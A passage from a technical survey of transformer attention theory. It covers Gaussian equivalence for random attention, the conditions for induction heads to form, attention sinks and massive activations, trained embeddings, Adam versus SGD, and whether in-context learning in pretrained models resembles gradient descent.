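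The formulas for recovering a hidden attention matrix of rank proportional to $d$ also rely on an unproved universality assumption, even when the tokens are Gaussian. Boncoraglio and colleagues make this assumption in their proof sketch when they introduce a Gaussian replacement.

In single-location regression, softmax attention is optimal because the noise along $k_*$, the direction that marks the relevant token, is Gaussian. If $k_*$ has small components on many independent coordinates, this noise is nearly Gaussian whatever the distribution of each coordinate. If $k_*$ is a single coordinate, the distribution of that coordinate matters, as the distributions of the informative factors do in Mai and Liao's model.

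### Softmax attention with random weights

Proofs are easier for fixed weights than for trained ones. In *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2025) take the tokens as given and draw the query and key matrices from a Gaussian distribution, as at the start of training. They prove that a linear function plus independent noise can replace softmax attention, a result called Gaussian equivalence.

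Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the logits and $g_{ij}$ the logit between query $i$ and token $j$ divided by $s$. For most of its singular values, the $L\times L$ matrix of attention weights has the same limiting distribution as the matrix with entries

$$\frac1L\Big(1+s\,g_{ij}+\sqrt{e^{s^2}-1-s^2}\;\xi_{ij}\Big),$$

where the $\xi_{ij}$ are independent standard Gaussians. The first term corresponds to plain averaging over the prompt and gives one singular value close to 1. Almost all other singular values are of order $1/\sqrt L$.

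To prove this, Hayase and colleagues first show that the softmax denominators are nearly equal for all queries, so they can replace the denominators with a constant. The remaining exponential has a linear part with variance $s^2$ and a nonlinear part with variance $e^{s^2}-1-s^2$. They approximate the exponential by polynomials and use an existing theorem to show that the nonlinear part affects the singular values as independent noise would, although the individual attention weights do not become Gaussian.

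The linear part accounts for 88% of the variance around plain averaging at $s=0.5$, 58% at $s=1$ and 7% at $s=2$. The total variance also gives the effective number of tokens $Le^{-s^2}$ from the section on long prompts. In that section, the prompt was long enough for the random deviations of the output to disappear, but here $L$ grows only in proportion to $d$, so the noise-like part remains.

An earlier model treated the attention weights as independent before normalisation, which leads to the Marchenko–Pastur law for the squared singular values. Hayase and colleagues show that the true distribution extends further, because logits that share a query or key token are dependent. In simulations with $L=d=1000$ and $s=1$, their prediction closely matched most of the singular values, but there were a few large ones that the theorem does not describe.

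### Conditions on temperature and inputs

The theorem requires $s$ to stay fixed as the prompt length $L$ grows. Hayase and colleagues give heuristic reasons to expect a breakdown when $s$ reaches the order of $\sqrt{\ln L}$, which is about 2.6 for 1,000 tokens and 3.7 for a million. At $s=\sqrt{\ln L}$, the formula for the effective number of tokens gives 1, so a few tokens can dominate each query.

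They also simulated the extreme case $s=50$ with 1,000 tokens, where each query gives almost all its weight to one token. Each squared singular value is then close to a whole number, which is the number of queries that give most of their weight to a particular token. The distribution of these values was close to Poisson with mean 1.

The condition on the inputs is stricter, since all tokens must have the same length and be exactly perpendicular, which means that $L$ cannot exceed $d$. A prompt that contains the same token twice violates it. Independent Gaussian tokens also violate it when $L$ is comparable to $d$, because each pair is only nearly perpendicular, and the small overlaps between many tokens add up and change the singular values. Hayase and colleagues expect that an extension to general inputs is possible but have not proved one.

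### Several heads and linear readouts

*Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) extends the result to the output of a layer with a fixed number of heads. The same linear function plus noise can replace each head's attention weights, with independent noise for different heads. This replacement preserves the distribution of the output's singular values after the component from plain averaging is removed.

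The query and key matrices must still be Gaussian, but the value and output matrices need not be. They can depend on the keys, as long as they are independent of the queries and do not grow too fast. The tokens must still be perpendicular, and $s$ must still be fixed.

Hayase and Karakida tested the theorem in simulations with random weights and perpendicular inputs, using the dimensions of seven published models, including BERT and GPT-3. At $s=1$, the squared singular values of softmax attention differed from those of its Gaussian equivalent by an average of between 0.24% and 2.82% of their mean. The simulations show that the limit is accurate at realistic dimensions, but not that it describes trained models processing text.

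The theorem also predicts how well a linear model can learn from the outputs of a frozen random attention layer. In one example, Hayase and Karakida added heads while keeping the total number of attention weights fixed, so the total value width grew and the output width shrank. The error in the estimated coefficients peaked twice, near where the total value width equals $L$ and near where the output width equals $L$. Both peaks have the same cause as the peak in double descent.

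Reusing one head's keys and values in other heads doesn't change the limiting distribution, but using the same matrix for keys and values within a head does. In a comparison with the same total width and number of weights, sharing between pairs of heads gave the lower coefficient error with two or four heads. Using one matrix for keys and values gave the lower error with eight or more, a reversal the theory predicted.

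### Nonlinear attention compared with linear regression

Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interpolation Error of Nonlinear Attention versus Linear Regression*, also fix the attention weights but make the tokens random again. Each token has the form $x_i=y_i\mu+z_i$, with a target $y_i$, a signal direction $\mu$ and noise $z_i$. The layer replaces the softmax with a function $f$, such as $\tanh$, applied to each logit. A ridge regression then predicts the targets from the layer's outputs.

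The interpolation error is the training error of this regression. A lower value means the outputs fit the given targets more closely, but does not imply better predictions on new tokens.

The theorem of Liao and colleagues is a universality result for attention with fixed weights. The noise coordinates must be independent with variance 1 and at most exponential tails, but they need not be Gaussian. For $U=I$ and tokens without signal, the logit between two different tokens is $z_i^\top z_j/\sqrt d$, a sum of many weak terms and therefore nearly Gaussian.

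Without a signal, they find that nonlinear attention has a higher interpolation error than ridge regression on the original tokens. This gap comes from how the ridge penalty affects the two sets of features. The targets are random here, so the subspace argument above applies. Without a penalty and with $L>d$, both methods would leave a share $1-d/L$ unexplained, as long as attention does not reduce the rank of the tokens.

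A signal changes the comparison, especially if the attention weights point in its direction. Liao and colleagues use $U=I+w_Kw_Q^\top$. The matrix of attention weights then contains the pattern $y_iy_j$ with a coefficient proportional to

$$\|\mu\|^2+(\mu^\top w_K)(\mu^\top w_Q).$$

For $\|\mu\|^2=2$, the coefficient is 2 when $w_K$ and $w_Q$ are perpendicular to $\mu$ and 6 when both equal $\mu$. With 2,048 tokens in 512 dimensions and a small ridge penalty, aligning the weights with $\mu$ made the errors of attention and linear regression nearly equal.

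Attention had the lower error in some settings, but it is less clear when this happens, because the paper attributes the advantage to a strong signal in one passage and a weak signal in another.

The function $f$ must also have a linear part, measured by $\mathbb{E}[\xi f(\xi)]$ for a standard Gaussian $\xi$. This number is 1 for $f(t)=t$, about 0.61 for $\tanh$ and 0 for the cosine. In experiments that held the variance of $f(\xi)$ fixed, a larger linear part gave a lower error. With the cosine, adding dimensions or strengthening the signal did little to reduce the error.

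Liao and colleagues argue that a truncated exponential gives the same output as softmax up to a scaling factor. But their error formula also requires $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2f(\xi)]=0$ for a function with mean zero. This condition holds for odd functions such as $\tanh$ but not for the exponential, so the evidence for softmax comes from simulations. As the ridge penalty increased, softmax attention with query and key weights from the pretrained language model GPT-2 followed the same trend on pure noise.

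## What text and learned token vectors contain that Gaussian prompts lack

The results in the previous section change the distribution of individual tokens, but almost all of them keep the tokens independent. Words in a text depend on each other, and they come from a finite vocabulary in which some are far more common than others. A language model also represents them with learned vectors, which have their own geometry.

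### Why independent tokens give no induction head

If a text contains "Avada Kedavra", a language model will usually predict "Kedavra" the next time "Avada" appears. The known mechanism for this takes two layers of attention. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies the identity of each token into the position after it. In the second, an induction head finds a position whose copied token matches the current token and outputs the token at that position.

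If the tokens are instead independent draws from a fixed distribution $p$, the context contains no information about the next token. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of $p$, and a constant output reaches it without attention. If $p$ changes from prompt to prompt, the context helps only through the number of times each token has occurred, because every ordering of the prompt is equally likely. A head that averages over the whole prompt can supply these counts, and knowing which token followed an earlier occurrence of the current one adds no further information. A previous-token head cannot lower the loss in either case, so training does not favour one, or an induction head that relies on it.

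If neighbouring tokens $a$ and $b$ are dependent, knowing the current token lowers the best possible loss by their mutual information,

$$\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is zero only for independent neighbours. Take a chain of two equally common symbols that repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9. Counts alone leave a loss of 0.69, and the current symbol lowers it to 0.33.

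Dependence between tokens is necessary for an induction head to emerge, but it is not sufficient. If the transition probabilities are the same in every text, the weights can store them. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) points out that sequences generated from such fixed probabilities often lack consistent repeated patterns, which prevents an induction head from emerging. With added trigger tokens, each of which always has the same successor within a sequence, two-layer transformers can learn the induction head.

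The Gaussian regression prompt puts each input and its label into one token, so the model doesn't need a previous-token head to pair them.

### How much repetition an induction head needs

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small two-layer GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens each. To detect induction heads, they gave each model a random string of 50 tokens twice in a row and measured how strongly each token in the second copy attended to the token after its first occurrence. On web text, no induction heads formed when the context held at most 16 tokens, or when only 30% of the text chunks contained a repeated pair of neighbouring tokens.

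For finer control, they generated sequences from the pair frequencies of web text and imposed repeats on the second half of each. They varied the frequency $f$ with which a token reappears in the context, and the reliability $r$ with which its earlier successor follows again. Across 60 models, induction heads formed roughly when

$$r>0.156\,f^{-0.378}.$$

If half of all tokens are reappearances, a reliability of 20% is enough. If only 1% are, it has to be about 89%.

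They also replaced the web-text frequencies with artificial processes. When the underlying process drew every token independently, no heads passed the attention test for induction heads, even with $f=r=0.9$. The argument above does not explain this, since the imposed repeats make copying useful. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a model may not learn to use past tokens if the next token does not depend on the current one. Some of these models did partly copy by other measures, so the result depends on how one defines an induction head.

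Induction heads also appeared at a predictable point in training on ordinary web text. With a batch of $b$ sequences of length $L$, they appeared after about $574{,}000\;b^{0.63}L^{0.38}$ training tokens, which is 0.8 billion for $b=1{,}024$ and $L=2{,}048$. Model size made no significant difference to the timing between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

### Theories of copying

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) study the previous-token head on its own. The inputs are still independent, equally likely symbols, but the label at each position is the symbol before it, so order matters only through the labels. A single attention layer with positional encodings has to learn the shift. Lavie and colleagues put a Gaussian prior on the weights and calculate the most probable attention pattern after $B$ training sequences. They assume this pattern is a mixture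 of uniform attention and attention to the previous token, which leaves two order parameters.

With a vocabulary of $N$ symbols, linear attention first learns to average over the context, starting at about $N^2$ sequences, and then gradually learns to copy at around $L^{3/2}N^{1/2}$ sequences. Softmax attention averages uniformly from the start, so it only has to learn copying. To copy usefully, it must give the previous token a logit that exceeds the others by an amount of order $\ln L$. As this gap grows, the prior's penalty on squared logits rises before the predictions improve much, so uniform attention and copying are separate optima. Copying becomes the better optimum when the number of sequences reaches order $L\ln^2L$, and the solution jumps to it.

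In the main example, the jump came at about 300 sequences. Networks trained with Adam agreed closely with the theory, although for linear attention Lavie and colleagues report only the runs that reached the global optimum. They conclude that the change in softmax attention comes without any observable signal. However, their theory describes a jump that occurs as the amount of data increases, whereas induction heads appear abruptly in language models as training proceeds.

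Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, use tokens that really do depend on one another. In their main example, the next token has the distribution

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(F_1\bar x_1+F_2\bar x_2+F_3\bar x_3\big),$$

where $\bar x_1$ is the average of the four most recent tokens, written as one-hot vectors (a 1 in the coordinate of that symbol and 0 elsewhere). $\bar x_2$ and $\bar x_3$ are the averages of the four tokens before those and the four before that. The fixed matrix $F_1$ is the largest and $F_3$ the smallest, so recent tokens matter most.

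A one-layer transformer with three heads learned the groups in stages, although it could have assigned one group to each head immediately. At step 60 all three heads attended mainly to the most recent group. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own. When the three matrices were equally large, the model learned one group first and the other two together. Small training sets also reduced the number of stages. With 600 sequences, the model gave the third group almost no weight.

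For the proofs, Yüksel and colleagues replace next-token prediction with a regression task in which the inputs are independent and isotropic. The loss then depends only on second moments, so standard Gaussian tokens would give the same loss. In this version, heads that start equal all converge to the most important position, and heads that start nearly equal follow the same path for a limited time. A further theorem shows how one head moves to the second position, but it assumes that the other heads adjust instantly and that the departing head is already biased towards that position.

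Both theories' results about order therefore assume independent inputs. *Focus and Dilution*, discussed in the section on the order and speed of learning, instead keeps the dependence between successive states of a Markov chain in its gradient-flow analysis.

### Unequal word frequencies

Two independent Gaussian vectors are never identical, but words in a text repeat often, some much more than others. Zipf's law, a good approximation for natural languages, says that the $j$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/j$. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the most common word makes up 10% of the text, and the rarer half of the vocabulary makes up 7%. Two randomly chosen words from the text are the same with probability 1.7%, compared with 0.01% if all words were equally common.

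In an influential early study, which Aoyama and colleagues summarise, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained models to classify images from a few labelled examples in the prompt. The models relied more on the prompt, and less on what their weights had stored, when similar items appeared in clusters (burstiness), when items within a class varied, and when the labels of classes changed. Only Zipfian class frequencies led to strong learning both from the prompt and in the weights.

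In later experiments, Aoyama and colleagues found a smaller role for word frequencies. They compared Zipfian, Gaussian and uniform frequencies, with and without groups of words that have similar successors. At $f=r=0.9$, every process with dependent neighbours produced induction heads, and at $f=r=0.1$ none did. The frequencies mattered only at $f=0.1$ and $r=0.3$, close to the boundary between these outcomes, where the only process to produce induction heads had Zipfian frequencies, dependent neighbours and word groups. This result qualifies the earlier one without contradicting it, because the experiments used two-layer models and tested copying rather than image classification.

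Part of the effect of unequal word frequencies has a counterpart in the Gaussian theory. The second moments of one-hot tokens form a diagonal matrix whose entries are the word frequencies, so common words act like directions of high variance. In linear attention with rank-one keys and queries, the time before the layer learns a direction depends only on second moments and is inversely proportional to the square of that direction's variance. In regression on one-hot inputs, if frequencies follow Zipf's law and the heads start equally small, this time would therefore be 10,000 times as long for the hundredth most common word as for the most common.

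### A mean that all tokens share

Token vectors inside a trained transformer are far from isotropic. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that what one layer of a Llama model adds to its token vectors lies mostly in about 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. A Gaussian with a suitable covariance could reproduce this concentration, but not the vectors' other irregularities.

Learned token vectors have a large mean, which Gaussian prompts lack. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-0.6B on 100 billion tokens and examined its activations, the vectors that pass between its parts. Late in training, the mean vector in the deepest layer had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the leading singular direction, so most of the anisotropy there comes from a mean that all tokens share.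 In deep layers, the mean also accounted for about 95% of the squared size of a typical entry among the largest 0.1%, up from a negligible share early in training.

After subtracting the mean, Cao and colleagues found that the distribution of single coordinates was much closer to a Gaussian. With mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, a Gaussian coordinate $Y$ satisfies

$$P(|Y|>t)=\Phi\Big(\frac{m-t}{\tau}\Big)+\Phi\Big(\frac{-m-t}{\tau}\Big),$$

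where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $m=3\tau$, values beyond $5\tau$ are about 40,000 times as common as for $m=0$. Such values cause trouble in training with four-bit numbers, because a few large entries force a coarse scale on all the others. Storing the mean separately reduced the increase in loss over 16-bit training to 1.19%, compared with 2.05% for an existing method. The finding supports a Gaussian model with a nonzero mean for single coordinates, but it does not show that whole vectors are Gaussian or that tokens are independent.

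To see what a shared mean does to attention, write each token as $z_i=m+\zeta_i$ and the query as $z=m+\zeta$, where $m$ is now a vector. The logit is then

$$z_i^\top Uz=m^\top Uz+\zeta_i^\top Um+\zeta_i^\top U\zeta .$$

The first term is the same for every token, so it cancels in softmax attention but not in linear attention. The second gives certain tokens higher attention scores regardless of the query. In an infinite Gaussian prompt, it only adds the constant $V\Sigma Um$ to the output. But if one token has an unusually large $\zeta_i^\top Um$, every query attends to it.

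### Huge coordinates and attention sinks

Many heads in language models attend mostly to one token, usually the first, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It often also has a massive activation, meaning a few coordinates of its vector are orders of magnitude larger than normal.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the length of the first token's vector and the attention that token receives in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. In the early layers, the vector's length jumped by a factor of $10^3$ to $10^4$. In the same layers, the share of heads whose average attention to the first token was at least 30% rose to nearly 100%.

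They also prove that one very long vector dominates the whole prompt. Let $X$ be the matrix of token vectors, $M$ the squared length of the first and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the rest. Projecting all tokens onto the direction of the first gives a lower bound on the largest singular value $\sigma_1$:

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\sum_{i>1}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i ,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between token $i$ and the first token. If the first of 1,000 tokens is 1,000 times as long as the others, $X$ has at least 99.9% of its squared size in one direction. The average of $z_iz_i^\top$ over such a prompt describes one token, not the distribution of the rest. The theorem takes the long vector as given and does not explain why training produces it.

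Modern transformers normalise every token's length before attention, so the long vector does not enter the logits at full size. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that in Llama and Qwen models, the huge coordinates come from one or two early blocks, mainly feedforward ones. Normalisation then shrinks the token's other coordinates to almost nothing, which leaves nearly the same vector in every text. A head can learn to give this vector a high logit.

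In seven models, over 98% of vocabulary items triggered massive activations in first position but rarely did so elsewhere. The remaining items were mostly rare characters whose embeddings (input vectors) were still close to their random starting values, probably because training had seldom updated them. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single input coordinate of the feedforward network and finds that another recent explanation holds for only a few models.

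It is less clear whether sinks need massive activations. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the feedforward contribution to the first token in the first layer of a trained LLaMA3 8B, the sinks disappeared. Sun and colleagues instead changed the architecture and trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The sink ratio below measures how many heads have a sink. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower perplexity is better.

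| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| 8 dimensions per head instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

The second and third designs have far smaller activations but keep their sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a similar result for a design that weakens the gradients through the value matrices. The two kinds of experiment are compatible, because a trained model can depend on massive activations for its sinks, while a model that cannot form such activations learns to make sinks in another way.

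A sink lets a head switch itself off, because its value vector is often close to zero. If the sink has logit $b$ and value zero, and the other tokens have logits $g_i$, the output is

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{g_i}\,Vz_i}{e^{b}+\sum_i e^{g_i}} .$$

This is softmax-1 from the section on several heads, with $e^b$ as the constant in the denominator. If $b=9.6$ and the other tokens' logits are standard Gaussians, the sink takes 90% of the weight when there are 1,000 other tokens, but only 8% when there are 100,000. A single token with a fixed logit has no effect in the infinite-prompt limit, so that limit cannot describe sinks.

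### Embeddings that training shapes

Gaussian vectors do describe embeddings at the start of training, since models usually draw them at random. Training then changes them together with the attention weights. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, study this for a model that classifies texts as positive or negative. Each word $s$ has an embedding $E_s$, a trainable vector $p$ acts as the query, and a fixed vector $v$ reads off the answer:

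$$f=\sum_{i=1}^L a_i\,v^\top E_{x_i},\qquad a_i\propto e^{p^\top E_{x_i}} .$$

At the start, attention is almost uniform and the output is close to zero. An occurrence of word $s$ in a text with label $y=\pm1$ therefore pushes $E_s$ in the direction $yv$. After one gradient step of size $\eta$,

$$E_s\approx E_s^{(0)}+\frac{\eta}{2}\,\alpha_s\,v,\qquad \alpha_s=\frac1L\,\mathbb E\big[y\cdot(\text{occurrences of }s)\big],$$

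where the expectation is an average over the training texts. Words that are common and typical of one label move furthest. The first training step thus creates the kind of shift that the experimenter builds into single-location regression.

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues then fix the embeddings and train $p$ by gradient flow. They assume that every text has exactly one word that occurs only with its label, while all its other words are equally common with both labels. The length of $p$ grows without bound. If its direction converges, the attention selects every label-specific word, though without further conditions it may also select some irrelevant ones. For ten texts of ten words, the theorem requires $d$ to exceed $10^{89}$. Better evidence for realistic sizes comes from a two-layer attention model they trained on IMDB and Yelp reviews. Words more typical of one label had larger overlaps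 with $v$ and received higher attention scores.

*Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) follows embeddings for longer, starting from very small weights. The embeddings first reflect how often each token occurs with each label, and only later the joint statistics of a token, its label and the surrounding tokens. The surrounding tokens have a later effect because their contributions contain more embedding factors, each of which is tiny at the start. In an addition task, the number embeddings first formed an ordered line and later separated into odd and even.

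### Early weights as corpus statistics

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about the distribution of the text. It analyses next-word prediction in a transformer with several softmax attention layers, a causal mask, positional encodings and residual connections, but no MLPs. Words enter as one-hot vectors without an embedding matrix, so the theory leaves out the changes that Yao and colleagues study.

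Two tables of word statistics determine the early weights. In a vocabulary of $N$ words, the first has the entries

$$\bar B_{ij}=P(i)\Big(P(j\mid i)-\frac1N\Big),$$

where $P(j\mid i)$ is the probability that word $j$ comes directly after word $i$. The second, $\bar\Phi$, records how often word $j$ appears anywhere before word $i$, minus an average. If words were independent and equally common, both tables would be zero, and so would all the leading terms of the weights. Unequal frequencies or dependence between words are thus what start the learning.

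After $s$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ from very small weights, the output matrix is close to $s\eta\,\bar B$. For large $s$, the value matrix of every layer is close to $\frac12(s\eta)^2\,\bar\Phi^\top\bar B^\top$. The query-key matrix grows like $\frac18(s\eta)^4$ times a matrix that combines $\bar B$ and $\bar\Phi$ and gives high scores to words that help predict what follows the query. At $s\eta=0.02$, the three factors are $2\times10^{-2}$, $2\times10^{-4}$ and $2\times10^{-8}$. Attention therefore develops after the output layer, as in several earlier results.

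Im and colleagues tested the formulas by training a three-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a 3,000-word vocabulary and sequences of 200 words. In $\bar\Phi$, "fish" had strong links to "pond" and "lake". At a learning rate of 0.005, the theorem covers only the first five steps. Yet the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights never fell below 0.998 over 100 passes through the data, partly because the weights moved little at that low rate.

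With a learning rate ten times higher, the cosine similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the level of random guessing among 3,000 words, to 5.35, so the formulas stay informative well after the model has begun to learn. Cosine similarity compares only the direction of the weights, so a high value doesn't confirm their size.

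Im and colleagues also compared the predicted word associations with those in Pythia-1.4B, a language model with MLPs and many heads, using statistics from 100,000 web texts. Early in training, the agreement was strong in every layer, except in the first layer's attention. The weights then gradually moved away from the predictions, beginning in the earlier layers.

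## How the predictions fare in larger and pretrained transformers

Researchers have tested the theory's predictions beyond a single attention layer in three ways. Some train a fuller transformer, with more layers, softmax and MLPs, on the same synthetic task, so any change in the result comes from the architecture or its training. Others switch to a different synthetic task to see whether a prediction holds only for regression. The hardest test uses a language model trained on text. Its architecture, data and training objective all differ from those in the theory, so if a prediction fails, it is unclear which assumption was wrong.

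| Prediction | Kind of test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention learns one step of gradient descent | same task, more layers | deeper models came closer to ridge regression or least squares |
| A fixed matrix fails when the input covariance changes | same task, 12 layers | the model handled new covariances at the original scale, but not at much larger scales |
| Learning new rules takes about $d$ training rules | same task, 2 and 8 layers | slightly fewer than $d$ with 2 layers, about $2{,}000\,d$ with 8 |
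| Test error peaks at a number of prompts proportional to $d^2$ | same task, up to 3 layers | the peak appeared, but the models' width also grew with $d$ |
| Test rules in directions that were rare in training cost more | same task, 2 layers | predicted and measured errors had nearly the same ranking |
| The last attention layer learns first | small model trained on text | the first layer settled first |
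| Softmax beats linear attention when one token matters | language models | models without softmax attention were worse at retrieving facts |
| Large logits slow convergence to the long-prompt limit | language model | convergence was slower at larger logits |
| Query-key matrices have a bulk of singular values and a few outliers | language models | qualitative resemblance, without a fit |

The regression tests often allow a numerical comparison, while the tests on language models mostly compare trends.

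### Why Adam beats plain gradient descent

Researchers can also start from a known behaviour of full transformers and look for it in a simple model. Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) did this for the choice of optimiser in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains image networks well but transformers poorly. Engineers therefore use Adam, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient.

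The model has three layers of linear attention and no MLPs. It is trained on the usual regression prompts, with inputs and rules drawn from $N(0,I)$, $d=5$ and 20 examples. Ahn, Yun and colleagues call this the minimal setting that reproduces every feature they were looking for, which implies a single layer is not enough. They chose the best of ten learning rates for each optimiser and repeated every run with six random seeds.

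Adam reached a lower training loss than SGD, as in full transformers. The small model also reproduced four other features that earlier studies had found:

- The gradient noise, which is the difference between the gradient on a batch and the true gradient, had heavier tails than a Gaussian. A likely reason is that each gradient multiplies many Gaussian coordinates together.
- The loss was more unevenly curved along SGD's path. The measure is the largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix divided by the median one. After 750 steps it was 1.76 times as large for SGD as for Adam. In three layers of a full transformer, an earlier study had found factors between 1.65 and 3.54.
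- The curvature in the direction of each step was lower for Adam.
- The curvature tended to grow with the size of the gradient, though less clearly.

To find out whether heavy-tailed data cause these features, Ahn, Yun and colleagues compared two kinds of inputs with uniformly random directions. Every input of the first kind had length one, while the squared lengths of the second kind followed a gamma distribution with shape 0.1 and mean 1, so most inputs were very short and a few were very long. Heavy tails make the task much harder for a single linear layer. According to the fourth-moment formula from the section on other input distributions, the best layer with 20 examples leaves 17% of the label variance unexplained for fixed-length inputs, 23% for Gaussian inputs and 73% for the heavy-tailed ones.

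In the three-layer model, heavy-tailed inputs slowed both optimisers considerably, made the gradient noise heavier-tailed and widened the gap in curvature. But Adam's relative speed advantage did not change noticeably, so heavy-tailed noise is unlikely to be the main reason for it. An earlier experiment on full transformers supports this, since Adam also outperformed the other optimiser when every step used the whole dataset and there was no gradient noise. The gap between the optimisers did grow steadily as the number of layers increased from two to eight.

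The agreement is mostly qualitative and concerns features that were already known. Ahn, Yun and colleagues concede that their findings have no solid theoretical foundation and that regression may not capture the features of language data. The small model makes controlled experiments easy, but it has not settled the question of Adam's advantage over SGD, which Simon and colleagues still list as an open problem in 2026.

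### Do language models learn in context by gradient descent?

Von Oswald and colleagues claimed that transformers learn in context by gradient descent, and they based this claim on models trained for simple regression tasks. Dai and colleagues (2023) went further and described in-context learning in pretrained language models as implicit fine-tuning.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the claim that transformers learn in context by gradient descent conflates two hypotheses. The weaker is that for a given task, some weights make a transformer's in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger is that ordinary pretraining produces such weights, and that the equivalence then holds for every well-defined task. The proofs for linear attention support the weaker hypothesis and also show that training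 on regression prompts finds such weights for regression, but they do not address pretraining on text.

Shen and colleagues' evidence against the stronger hypothesis includes a comparison of weights. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the key matrix's entries would be zero at the size of the language model LLaMA-7B, whereas the real matrices are far less sparse. This is weak evidence, because rotating the token vectors and adjusting the weights to match gives a dense matrix that computes the same thing. Shen and colleagues also object that the construction needs a factor of one over the number of examples, which the model has no obvious way to obtain, but softmax attention supplies such a factor through its normalisation.

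The order of the examples provides stronger evidence. A gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of its examples, so an equivalent in-context learner must too. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied more than they did after fine-tuning with SGD or Adam, whose results can depend on order. This rules out an exact equivalence with full-batch gradient descent, but not an approximate one. Most single-layer theory leaves out the order of the prompt.

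In the main experiment, LLaMA-7B either received one, two, four or eight labelled examples in the prompt or was fine-tuned on the same examples and then tested without them. The tasks were news topics, film review sentiment and two tests of whether one statement follows from another. Fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over the examples and changed either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, where the theory suggests that an internal regression model might sit. Shen and colleagues compared the two methods in three ways:

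- accuracy, counting an answer as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary
- the share of the ten most probable tokens that the two methods had in common
- the cosine similarity of the probabilities of those shared tokens, reduced when fewer tokens were shared

The methods differed on all three measures. In-context learning was usually more accurate and improved faster as the number of examples grew. Fine-tuning needed far more data:

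| Task | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 42% | 69% |
| Entailment (CB) | 39% | 72% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 49% | 75% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 36% | 65% |

Shen and colleagues report that in-context learning achieved comparable accuracy with only a few examples. They suggest the model may recognise a familiar task in the prompt and then rely on what it learned in pretraining.

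The two measures of token overlap are harder to interpret. Two prompts with the same examples in different orders gave more similar outputs than in-context learning and fine-tuning did. But Shen and colleagues also found little overlap between most pairs of fine-tuned models that differed in learning rate and number of passes, so low overlap alone does not show that a method is not gradient descent. Fine-tuning to convergence is also very different from the one or few steps the theory predicts, and those steps would act on a small internal model whose location nobody knows. Shen and colleagues say that searching all sets of weights was computationally infeasible, and they conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

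The results are consistent with von Oswald and colleagues' experiments on regression, but they count against the broader claim about pretrained models, especially in its exact form. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an equivalence for every task may be too strong a hypothesis, and that a version restricted to certain tasks or numbers of examples might be more reasonable.

More recent work has extended the idea to other algorithms. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which can use a nonlinear measure of similarity between inputs. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, study prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. They construct attention weights that combine the answers in proportion to their scores, much as the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE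 does. The correspondence concerns the direction in which hidden states move, and it is exact only under simplifying conditions. Like the original construction for regression, the proof shows that attention can do this but doesn't establish that pretrained models do. Kaneko and Baldwin measure the strength of the correspondence in experiments.

Another limitation is the narrow range of prompts. *Learning without training* (2025) points out that studies linking in-context learning to gradient descent in standard transformers have mostly used prompts made of input-output pairs.

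### What additional layers do

A single linear layer cannot adapt to a covariance that changes between prompts, but additional layers can help. Suppose half of the directions have variance 1 and half have variance 0.25, and a new random rotation changes these directions in every prompt. Even with infinitely long prompts, the best single layer leaves 11% of the label variance unexplained. Two layers can reach zero error by taking two gradient steps, one of size 1 that removes the error in the directions with variance 1, and one of size 4 that removes the rest.

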